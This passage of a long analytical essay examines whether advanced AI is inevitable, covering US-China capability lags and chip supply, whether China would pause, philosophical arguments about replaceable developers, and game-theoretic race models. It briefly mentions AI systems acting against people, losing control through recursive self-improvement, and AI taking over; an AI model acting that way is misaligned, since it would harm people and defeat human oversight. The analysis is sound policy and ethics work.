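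The effect would also take time to appear. Chinese developers could keep learning from the last American models for months after a halt, and would be slowed most when they tried to go beyond them. This is a reason to expect short delays for capabilities just ahead of the current frontier and longer delays for capabilities well past it.

A developer can stop helping its followers while it continues to train models. ChinaTalk considers a rule that makes American companies test new models for an extra six months before release. Chinese developers would then have nothing new to learn from for about six months, so the true gap between American and Chinese models might stay the same or even widen. The rule would delay the public's access to better AI, but the models would still exist inside the companies.

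### Who has the chips and the money

A follower can take the lead only if it can pay for frontier training and get the chips. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the best AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Printing the finest patterns on a chip requires extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Anthropic notes that Chinese chipmakers have no access to these machines, and that China can't yet make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips use.

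The replaceability argument is much weaker for some suppliers than for developers. OpenAI and Google could carry on with similar models if Anthropic stopped, but nobody else could sell chipmakers the same machines if ASML stopped. The shortage would eventually affect every developer.

Estimates of the American advantage in AI computing power vary with what people count. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which projected that without smuggling America would add 31 times as much as China in 2026. The projected ratio fell to 10 with smuggling at its usual rate, and to about 2 if the US government allowed sales of advanced chips to China.

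The last of those figures means that American policy would strongly affect how fast China could fill the gap. A halt by American developers would leave many chips without their main buyers. The delay might be short if chipmakers could sell those chips to Chinese companies. Otherwise, Chinese developers would have to rely on chips made in China, smuggled chips and data centres rented abroad.

A leader that holds back also loses its advantage more slowly than one might expect. As ChinaTalk points out, each step up in ability takes a multiple of the previous step's computing power. With an advantage of 16 to 1, or four doublings, American developers could give up half their computing power and still be ahead by 8 to 1, or three doublings.

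Alexander guessed, before GPT-6 appeared, that training it would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Most companies could not come close to affording that, and Chinese companies have less money to spend. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Chinese AI companies might earn more if American companies stopped improving their models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries reporting by Bloomberg Businessweek, describes Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a model from Shanghai's MiniMax. Its founder says he would use Anthropic if cost didn't matter. Chinese models are therefore already good substitutes for much everyday work. Their makers may not be able to advance the frontier, though, as Epoch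 expects companies with a tenth of the computing power to fall short there.

The Chinese state could provide the money. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) mentions a single chip fund of $47.5 billion, the third of its kind in a decade. Yet China started its big domestic chip programmes years before the American export controls, and its developers still complain of shortages. Alexander says the Chinese themselves expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Epoch thinks the gap in abilities is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about what happens later.

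### Whether China is racing

The delay also depends on what Chinese developers and officials want. If they mean to build superintelligence, they would keep going after an American halt, but they might see less reason to if they mainly want useful products.

Alexander says China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy. It accepts a lag of a year or two in models while it builds up its chip industry, and tries to win by using AI in factories, robots, drones and weapons. He argues that Chinese leaders can't really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would worry more about America building it first. He makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek. Alexander says his account comes mostly from personal conversations, though it resembles the conclusions of the policy analysts Nathan Barnard and Dean Ball.

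His inference from China's relaxed attitude is not very strong. Chinese leaders may believe in superintelligence but be unable to get the chips, in which case they might well concentrate on applications and present this as a deliberate strategy.

Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, and says that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories trying to reach the frontier. As evidence, it cites state spending, the military's plans for AI, and the methods Chinese companies use to get around American restrictions. But it also reports that Beijing gives high priority to AI in robots and other machines, and to its AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy and the state. Anthropic and Alexander therefore agree on much of what China is doing, but disagree over whether Beijing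 also intends to lead at the frontier.

Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI is sceptical of much of the evidence for a Chinese lead, and says in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. That objection applies to state spending, which shows that Beijing cares about chips and AI but not that it is trying to build superintelligence. Epoch AI, however, sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government is moving towards a bigger push for AGI.

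The evidence so far suggests that the Chinese government is more focused on deploying AI than on racing to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies clearly want to reach the frontier, and DeepSeek may want to go further. But an American halt would be a reason to change plans. Chinese officials might see a chance to take the lead, or feel less pressure to keep up. No such halt has happened, and China's strategy of following is poor evidence of what it would do if nobody were ahead.

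### Whether China would pause

On 8 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

This is plausible as a description of autumn 2026. El Financiero reported in October that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed ready to slow down. But Bessent's argument depends on China carrying on even if the United States stopped, or offered to stop if China did too. No American government has made China such an offer or halted its own developers, so China's behaviour during a race can't show how it would respond. A Chinese minister could have read the same report and concluded that the Americans won't pause.

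Even if China refused to pause, its developers might slow down without American models to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, and that the United States may therefore not need an agreement to regulate its own companies.

China would also need time to pull ahead. The rule that a leader can pause for as long as its lead, which Amodei endorses in a passage that Qian quotes, holds only if Chinese developers keep up their pace. If they don't, the limit is

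longest safe pause = L/r.

If American developers stopped with a seven-month lead, Chinese developers would catch up in seven months at their present pace, in about nine at three-quarters of that pace, and in 14 at half. If a huge Chinese government programme raised their pace to one and a half times its present level, they would catch up in under five months. Bessent's warning is therefore reasonable for a long American halt but weak for a pause of a few months. It is weaker still as an objection to rules that slow American companies slightly. Alexander estimates that the main American safety bills of 2025 would add about 1% to the cost of training, which is tiny compared with America's tenfold advantage in computing power.

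Some people will find no lead large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". Someone could say the same about a two-year lead. Unless people who object to a pause on these grounds say how large a lead would be enough, no measurement of the gap could show they are wrong.

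### Which readings the evidence supports

The developers' argument rests partly on the premise that one company's abstention would barely delay advanced AI, which is largely right. Several American developers are within weeks or a few months of one another, so any one that abstained could expect the others to fill its place, though less quickly if it was about to make a major advance.

The same premise is doubtful for the United States as a whole. An American halt would plausibly delay advanced AI by at least four months, and quite possibly by more than a year. A year is long on Amodei's timetable, though some would call it a small postponement of something so important.

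No single developer can block advanced AI, and probably no single country can either, since China has the talent and could eventually get enough chips. Falling training costs also make AI more likely to arrive at some point, as Bostrom's argument suggests.

The lags don't support the claim that all the actors together couldn't prevent advanced AI. They measure how fast developers catch up when each is trying to, and in a joint halt none would be trying. If anything, the concentration of chips counts against the claim, since only a few governments and companies would have to agree. Whether they would agree, and keep to the agreement, depends on what each expects the others to do.

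## Whether "someone else will" excuses the builder

Even if a developer is replaceable, that alone doesn't show that it is morally permitted to build advanced AI. Heisenberg's remark that scientists are replaceable was about the history of physics, and someone who uses it as an excuse also needs a moral premise.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a scientist about to take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber, so the same excuse would cover almost any crime. Few people would accept it in those cases, yet he finds it hard to refute,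 especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

### Only the difference counts

Consequentialists can defend the scientist with a principle from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An act harms people, in the sense that matters morally, only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In one of Parfit's examples, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise them. I could be one of the four, but if I go elsewhere to save ten other people by myself, a fifth person will take my place. The miners live either way, but the ten die unless I go. I should therefore go, and ignore my "share" of the hundred lives.

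If a replaceable developer shouldn't count the harm its AI does as a reason against building, because the harm would happen anyway, then it shouldn't count the benefits as a reason for building either. For example, it can't cite medical cures in its defence if another company would produce the same cures in the same year. It can count only what its own choice changes, such as its profits and its employees' careers.

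However, a small difference is still a difference. Glover describes a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one person's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes the English text, in which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm". Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

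A developer that brings dangerous AI forward by a week, or gives its rivals one useful idea, is in the same position as the bandits. The harm to each person may be tiny, but billions of people suffer it. This doesn't refute the weapons scientist's excuse, because his replacement would do exactly the same harm.

Glover's better answer to the scientist is that even a replaceable person's choice has side effects. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful research that his replacement might not have done. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to do as little as he can without being fired, he will have to deceive his colleagues constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, as when people stop buying a currency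 because others have stopped.

Glover admits that side effects don't always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. He contrasts such people with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal would have attracted attention. A leading AI company is more like Russell. If it stopped because of the danger, legislators, investors and other companies' staff would notice, so its refusal might have an effect that no one else's would, even if other companies could replace its models.

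### Harm that people do together

Parfit didn't think the consequentialist principle was enough. In his example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither has made him worse off, because he would have died anyway, so if only the effects of single acts matter, neither has done anything wrong. Parfit considered this absurd. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

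Parfit then defines the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that is X and Y. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire isn't a murderer, because X and Y could have prevented the death without him. If two developers would each build a dangerous system whatever the other did, they are in the same position as the gunmen. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would have changed nothing, but on Parfit's 1984 view this excuses neither.

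Another of his cases is closer to the safer hands argument. X has tricked a man into drinking poison, which will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a different person's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it. He holds X alone responsible for the death, because Y wouldn't have killed the man if X hadn't poisoned him.

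A careful developer in effect claims to be like Y, saving what it can from a danger that its reckless rival has already created. This is right only if the world would be safe once the rival stopped, which means that the careful developer would then stop too or that its own system would be harmless. Otherwise, both companies belong to the responsible group. And if each company would stop if the other did, either could prevent the harm by stopping first, so neither can say that its choice makes no difference. The cases also differ because the victim in Parfit's story has already drunk the poison, while a rival that is still training its model can still stop.

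Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that the mistake had been his, and that the effects of single acts are enough to explain these cases. If X and Y each tried to kill the man without knowing about the other, each is to blame because he had reason to think he was doing harm. If they agreed in advance to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, since that made the other more likely to shoot. When someone loses nothing by holding back, even a slight chance that enough others will hold back is a sufficient reason to do so.

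Developers would say that they lose a great deal by holding back, and might leave the field to somebody worse. Parfit allowed that if one person's restraint would make things worse unless others joined in, what that person should do depends on what the others are likely to do. Under his later view, a developer therefore has a better excuse if it has good evidence that its rivals won't stop than if it hasn't tried to find out.

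Philosophers usually discuss this problem in terms of large groups. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which the results are bad if enough people do something, although no individual seems to make a difference. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so it is much easier to consider what would happen if a particular one stopped.

### Taking part

Many people think it is wrong to take part in something terrible even if their taking part makes no difference. Glover names this idea after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that an ordinary, courageous man could refuse to support a lie. The Gospel Coalition's *What Can Truth Do in a World Like This* quotes him, in translation, as saying that the lie might come to dominate the world, "but not through me".

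Philosophers call this kind of involvement complicity. Katz discusses shoppers who buy goods made in harmful ways, when so many others buy them that one purchase changes nothing. Katz argues that the purchase still contributes causally to the harm, just as each of several bullets contributes to a death, and can therefore make the shopper complicit. But Katz acknowledges that the contribution may be too small to explain why the shopper shouldn't make it. A frontier developer can't use that excuse, because it is one of a handful of companies and its contribution would be very large if one of its models caused a disaster.

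*Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's 1984 view and makes the wrongness of such acts depend on people's intentions. Two developers could then train the same model on the same day, and only one of them might be acting wrongly. This would be hard to apply to real companies because their motives are mixed. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (available on openparliament.ca), the AI researcher David Krueger listed the belief that "somebody else will" alongside the desire to make a lot of money and, for some people, the wish to see AI replace humanity.

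Glover was unpersuaded by Solzhenitsyn's principle. He discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who arrives in a small South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The traveller can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. Williams thought it was far from obvious that he should, because people's sense of what they can't bring themselves to do is part of who they are. Glover replies that a traveller who refused would be putting his own moral purity ahead of other people's lives. Glover might admire a man who couldn't pull the trigger, but would still think the man had made the wrong decision.

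This reply works only if refusing would make somebody worse off. If a developer is perfectly replaceable, nobody else is worse off when it refuses, and even a modest objection to taking part outweighs its private gains. "Someone else will" is therefore a poor excuse by itself. To answer the complicity objection, a developer has to claim that people would be worse off without it, which is the safer hands argument.

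### What the safer hands argument requires

For a developer's presence to improve the outcome, roughly four things have to be true:

1. It is safer than whoever would otherwise take its place.
2. It stays safer when competition makes safety expensive.
3. It influences other developers or governments for the better.
4. It doesn't speed up the race by more than it improves it.

The first condition depends on how the developer compares with its likely replacement, which for Anthropic means another American company rather than a Chinese one with weaker safeguards.

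Amodei himself has doubts about the second condition. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his January essay, in which he expects the intense race to make it "increasingly hard" for companies to deal with the risk of AI acting against people. He also worries that companies may save money by removing the filters that stop their models from helping with biological weapons. He sees legislation as the only solution. His concerns are credible partly because they don't make his industry look good.

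Critics think Anthropic has already begun to back away from its safety commitments. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses its leaders of breaking or quietly abandoning important ones, and questions whether its governance would survive real pressure. The post argues only one side, but how a company behaved when a promise became hard to keep is better evidence on this condition than the promise itself.

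On influence, Amodei says that other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. Anthropic also supported laws in California and New York that require frontier developers to be open about safety. Mowshowitz welcomes this support but calls the company's record on such laws "decidedly mixed", and complains that it argued against SB 1047, an earlier California bill he considered narrowly targeted. Influence can also backfire. Amodei warns that companies use similar training techniques, which may all fail in the same way, so a method with a hidden flaw could do more damage the more companies copied it.

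The fourth condition is the hardest to check, but a small example shows how much depends on it. Let q be the chance that the careful developer finishes first, s how many percentage points safer its system would be than a rival's, and i how many points of risk its influence removes from the rivals' systems. Let a be the number of months by which its presence brings advanced AI forward, and r the points of risk added by each month of lost preparation. Taking part reduces the risk of disaster only if

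q × s + (1 − q) × i > r × a.

Suppose the risk without the careful developer is 20%. The developer has a 40% chance of finishing first, its system would be 5 percentage points safer, and it has no influence on anyone else. Joining therefore lowers the risk by 2 points (40% of 5). If each month that AI arrives sooner adds half a point, bringing it forward by four months cancels the gain, and five months raises the total risk to 20.5%.

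| The careful developer | Safety gain | Speed-up that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Is 5 points safer, with no influence | 2.0 points | 4.0 months |
| Also makes rivals 1 point safer | 2.6 points | 5.2 months |
| Does so, but competition cuts its own advantage to 3 points | 1.8 points | 3.6 months |

These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a lost month adds only a tenth of a point, the developer in the first row could bring AI forward by 20 months before its presence did harm. Its case also looks better if it speeds up AI by only about seven weeks, which is how long one company's abstention might delay it. That would add 0.8 points. But the seven-week estimate is for a company that drops out today, so it leaves out whatever the company has already done to attract investment to the field and make its competitors hurry.

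### What every entrant can say

The safer hands argument is most persuasive when the stakes are very high. Parfit says that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If a disaster could kill all eight billion people, a developer that lowered the chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. Refusing to build because one doesn't want to be involved would then be like Williams's traveller refusing to shoot, but with far more lives at stake. A developer could use this defence without believing that AI is inevitable. It could build while campaigning for a law to stop everyone, including itself, as long as it expected to do a little good in the meantime.

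However, a developer that raised the chance by a tenth of a percentage point would cause eight million deaths on average. High stakes make it more important to know whether a company's presence helps or hurts, but they aren't evidence that it helps.

Every new entrant can also claim to be the safer one, as several founders of AI companies have. Suppose five groups are considering starting an AI company, and any of them would in fact make matters slightly worse. Each studies the question honestly but has a 20% chance of overrating itself and concluding that it would help. Only the groups that make this mistake go ahead, so if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

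Glover discusses the test "What if everyone did that?" and reports an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that the answer depends on how fully one describes the act. The results would be good if every developer that would improve the outcome took part. But developers can act only on what they believe, so it is more realistic to suppose that every developer that believed it would improve the outcome took part. The field might then fill up with companies that were wrong.

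A defender can reply that "someone else will" may be true in one case even if other people have claimed it falsely. If careful developers stayed out because careless ones use the same argument, only the careless would be left. This is fair, but it doesn't settle who should judge which claims are true, and people inside a company are badly placed to do it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith acknowledged this in November 2025, shortly after leaving the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he would accept shares at all, when he might lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. Founders usually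 have far more at stake than a new employee. A company that relies on the safer hands argument could make it more credible by saying in advance what evidence would lead it to stop, and by letting people who own none of its shares decide whether that evidence exists.

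## Whether competition compels, or only the expectation of it

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the U.S. government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They said no company could risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, since a joint slowdown may make AI safer but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat.

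Those facts fit two different situations. A company might keep racing even if it were certain that all the others had stopped, because it would most like to be alone at the frontier. Or it might prefer to stop if everyone else did, and race only because it expects the others to continue. To tell which is true, one has to ask what the company would do if it believed the others would stop.

A company might still race even if it expected its rivals to hold back. In that case the pressure comes from the rewards of racing, and hearing that AI is inevitable adds little to the reasons the company already has. If it would hold back too, then it is racing because it expects the others to race, and a claim that AI is coming regardless can change the outcome.

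The founders of Mechanize think that sooner is better, so they would presumably race even if their rivals didn't. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer a transition spread over centuries, which suggests that it would hold back if its rivals did. But such statements don't settle the matter, because any developer gains from its rivals' restraint and so has a reason to say "we'll stop if you do" whether or not it means it. A developer's conduct during a race doesn't settle it either, because both kinds of company race while others are racing. Looking at what each kind would gain and lose helps.

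### A model with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose to hold or to race without knowing the other's choice. If both hold, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a developer, all things considered.

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. But if both developers reason this way, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a thought experiment about two captured criminals who must each decide whether to betray the other. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the dilemma to work done at the research institute in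 the 1950s.

Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability c of a catastrophe that lowers everyone's payoff by 10. Everyone's expected payoff then falls by 10c unless both hold.

| Outcome for one developer | No risk | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| It holds alone | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the other developer holds, holding yields 3 and racing yields 4 − 10c, so holding is better when c is above 0.1. If the other developer races, holding yields −10c and racing yields 1 − 10c. Racing is then one point better however likely the catastrophe is, because holding alone can't prevent it.

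So above c = 0.1, neither choice is dominant, and each developer does best by doing what the other does. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable in it.

A developer in this position has to estimate the probability p that the other will hold. Its expected payoffs are

hold: 3p − 10c(1 − p)

race: 4p + (1 − p) − 10c, or 3p + 1 − 10c.

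Subtracting the second from the first leaves 10cp − 1, so holding is at least as good when

p ≥ 1/(10c).

A developer always gives up one point by holding, and it avoids an expected loss of 10c only if the other developer holds too. At c = 0.2, it should hold if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. At c = 0.15, it needs to think the other is at least two-thirds likely to hold. The greater the danger, the less a developer needs to trust its rival to justify holding.

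A fairly small change in belief can lead a developer to race instead of hold. At c = 0.2, a developer that is 60% confident its rival will hold expects 1 point from holding and 0.8 from racing, so it holds. If its confidence falls to 40%, it expects 0 from holding and 0.2 from racing, so it races. If both developers lose confidence in this way, each ends up with −1 instead of 3, although the technology and the rewards are the same.

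A developer with more rivals needs more confidence in each of them before it will hold. Suppose it has four rivals, any of which could cause the catastrophe by racing, and they decide independently. If the developer thinks each will hold with probability q, it thinks all four will hold with probability q^4. For that probability to reach a threshold of one half, q must be at least 0.5^(1/4), or about 84%. A developer that is 80% confident in each rival is only 41% confident in all four, so it races even though it expects each individual rival to hold.

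| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Confidence needed in one rival | Confidence needed in each of four |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 83% | 96% |
| 15% | 67% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 84% |
| 50% | 20% | 67% |

The last column depends heavily on the assumption that the rivals act independently. If the same law made all four hold, a 50% chance that the law passes and works would be enough at c = 0.2.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

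The model assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, dropped this assumption in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), after attending an AI safety event in October 2026 where people disagreed about whether the race was a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still. A player gains 1 by starting the process, and the process does expected damage r to both players.

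If the damage adds up, so that two processes do 2r of damage, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4. At r = 3/2, not starting is the dominant strategy, because a player loses more than it gains by starting the process, whatever the other player does. If the damage doesn't add up, the game at r = 3/2 is an assurance game. Damage wouldn't add up if such processes either always ended in disaster or never did, and nobody knew which. Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies somewhere between these extremes.

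Adding a number k to the earlier model covers the cases in between, where k is the extra danger from a second racer as a fraction of the danger from the first. When both race, each gets 1 − 10c(1 + k). A developer facing a racing rival can avoid a loss of 10ck by holding, so holding is better whatever the other does once c is above 1/(10k). If k is 0.2, the game is an assurance game for risks from 10% to 50%. If k is 0.5, it is one only for risks from 10% to 20%. If k is 1, there is no assurance game, and developers race below 10% and hold above it whatever they believe about one another.

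Expectations therefore matter most when the developers would all fail for the same reason, such as nobody knowing how to control these systems. If the main danger is that each company might make its own mistake, each additional developer adds another chance of disaster, and "they'll do it anyway" is a much worse reason to join the race.

Conitzer illustrates the assurance game with two tenants of a duplex that may have been built from extremely flammable materials. Both like candles, but if the materials are flammable, either tenant's candles will burn down both apartments. A tenant who is sure that the neighbour is lighting candles might as well light some too. Conitzer finds it crazy that they would ever both end up lighting candles, since not lighting them seems the natural default. His best explanation is that they used to light tiny candles without harm, and each expects the other to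 keep lighting candles out of habit, even though the shops now sell only very large ones.

He suggests that AI developers may be in the same position, because everyone pushed ahead with less ambitious AI, so everyone expects the others to push ahead with recursive self-improvement. In the numerical model, developers who thought c was 0.05 would have raced whatever they expected of one another, so their past conduct is poor evidence of what they would do if they thought it was 0.2. Habit can't be the whole explanation, though, because companies have also raised money and bought chips on the understanding that they would keep going, which makes holding more expensive than it would have been ten years ago.

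### What the model leaves out

The 10% threshold depends on the invented payoffs. If racing alone were worth 6 instead of 4, developers would be in a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reached 30%. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100 instead of 10, the dilemma would end at a risk of 1%. People who expect a decisive prize and a small risk can therefore see a prisoner's dilemma where people who fear extinction see an assurance game, without either group reasoning incorrectly. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the risk.

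Developers also disagree about the risk. Suppose company A thinks c is 0.2 and company B thinks it is 0.05. B races whatever A does. A would have liked to hold, but it races too once it understands B's view. The pressure on B is structural, while A is responding to a correct expectation that B will race. Both companies can end up racing even if neither thinks the risk is low. If both think c is 0.2 but each believes there is a 60% chance that the other thinks it is 0.05, each puts the chance of the other holding at 40% or less, and both race.

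Jensen Huang is sceptical about the risk, although his company sells chips rather than training the leading models. Even people who worry about AI don't share an estimate of the risk. Conitzer's working group at the October event tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants had fundamentally different scenarios in mind.

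The model also has only one round, while developers release new models every few weeks. In a repeated game, a developer can hold until the other races, and then race forever. Let d be how much a developer values the next round compared with the present one. With no risk of catastrophe, holding forever is worth 3/(1 − d), and racing once against a rival that then retaliates is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Holding is at least as good if d is at least one third. Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided each side can see what the other did (verification is a separate problem).

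This makes the test harder to apply, because a developer that would race in the last round might hold back in all the earlier ones. The threat of retaliation is also weakest in the case people worry about most, where one round could give somebody a permanent lead, because a developer would then have little reason to care about later rounds.

Some AI developers are further ahead than others, and each is made up of people with different interests. Political leaders have to win elections and executives have to keep their investors, so either may do things that are bad for the country or company as a whole.

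### From prisoner's dilemma to trust dilemma

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much care to take, and care slows it down. The danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they dislike the idea of a rival winning. It also rises when the teams know more about one another's progress, since a team that knows it is slightly behind may cut corners to get ahead. Knowing a rival's intentions is different, because in an assurance game a team that learns its rival means to hold back may hold back too.

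In that model, a disaster is never worse than total defeat by a bitter enemy. Someone who thinks AI could kill everybody will want a model that allows for a worse disaster, as later models usually do.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by cheating, and all suffer if nobody cooperates. Trust is p in the model above. The other four conditions concern payoffs, which contracts and laws can change. For example, if holding alone brought 0.5 instead of 0 before subtracting the risk, a developer at c = 0.2 would need only one-third confidence in its rival instead of one-half. Governments could therefore make restraint more likely without changing what anyone believes.

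In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons to avoid one. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. If so, a rival about to lose the race has a strong reason to start a war before it does. They also expect a race to raise the risk of losing control of the AI and to undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better strategy.

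This is a good reply to somebody who accepts those premises and thinks a race would be safe. It doesn't by itself get anyone out of the race, because a mutual race is still stable in a trust dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is probably the best-known case for an American lead, called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". That is a judgement about p, and he could hold it while agreeing with Katzke and Futerman about every payoff.

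*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Investors normally wait before doing something irreversible if a mistake would be very costly. The paper argues that this restraint disappears in a race to AGI because a catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser equally. That harm therefore cancels out when players compare their options, and they race however large it is.

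The same cancellation appears in the small model, but only when the other developer races. A player then loses 10c whether it races or holds, so making the loss a thousand times larger wouldn't change its choice. If the other developer might hold, the loss doesn't cancel, because holding could prevent the catastrophe. A player who ignores the catastrophe is in effect accepting the inevitability claim by assuming that p is zero.

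RAND researchers have worked on both sides of the question. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, considers both the returns that states earn on the way to AGI and their beliefs about costs and timing. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Returns along the way are a structural pressure, because a company that sells each new model loses money by holding back even if there is no great prize at the end.

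### How bad a catastrophe must be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. The main unknown is C, the harm from losing control, measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The paper's formulas give each state two thresholds for C. Above the lower threshold, a state pauses if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it pauses whatever its rival does.

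| Two evenly matched states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and small leads matter a lot | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, and small leads matter less | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, and small leads matter a lot | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the thresholds, they are in an assurance game. In the first row, this range runs from a catastrophe about one and a half times as bad as victory is good to one almost nine times as bad. A government that feared a worse catastrophe would pause even if it were sure its rival was racing, which no government does in the small model.

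The reason is that in Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's care affects the risk of catastrophe. In the first row, a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning against an equal rival, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. When both states pause, one of them still wins safely. "Pausing" here therefore looks more like careful development than a moratorium, and a state that really gave up superintelligence would give up more than the model counts. If a pausing state couldn't win at all, no catastrophe would be bad enough to make it pause against a racing rival.

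When one state is ahead, the two may choose differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with the other settings as in the first row. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. But the state behind keeps racing even against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", and it is close to what Bessent had in mind when he said the Chinese wouldn't pause. It also depends on how the state behind judges the danger, since that state would pause too if C were above about 3.6.

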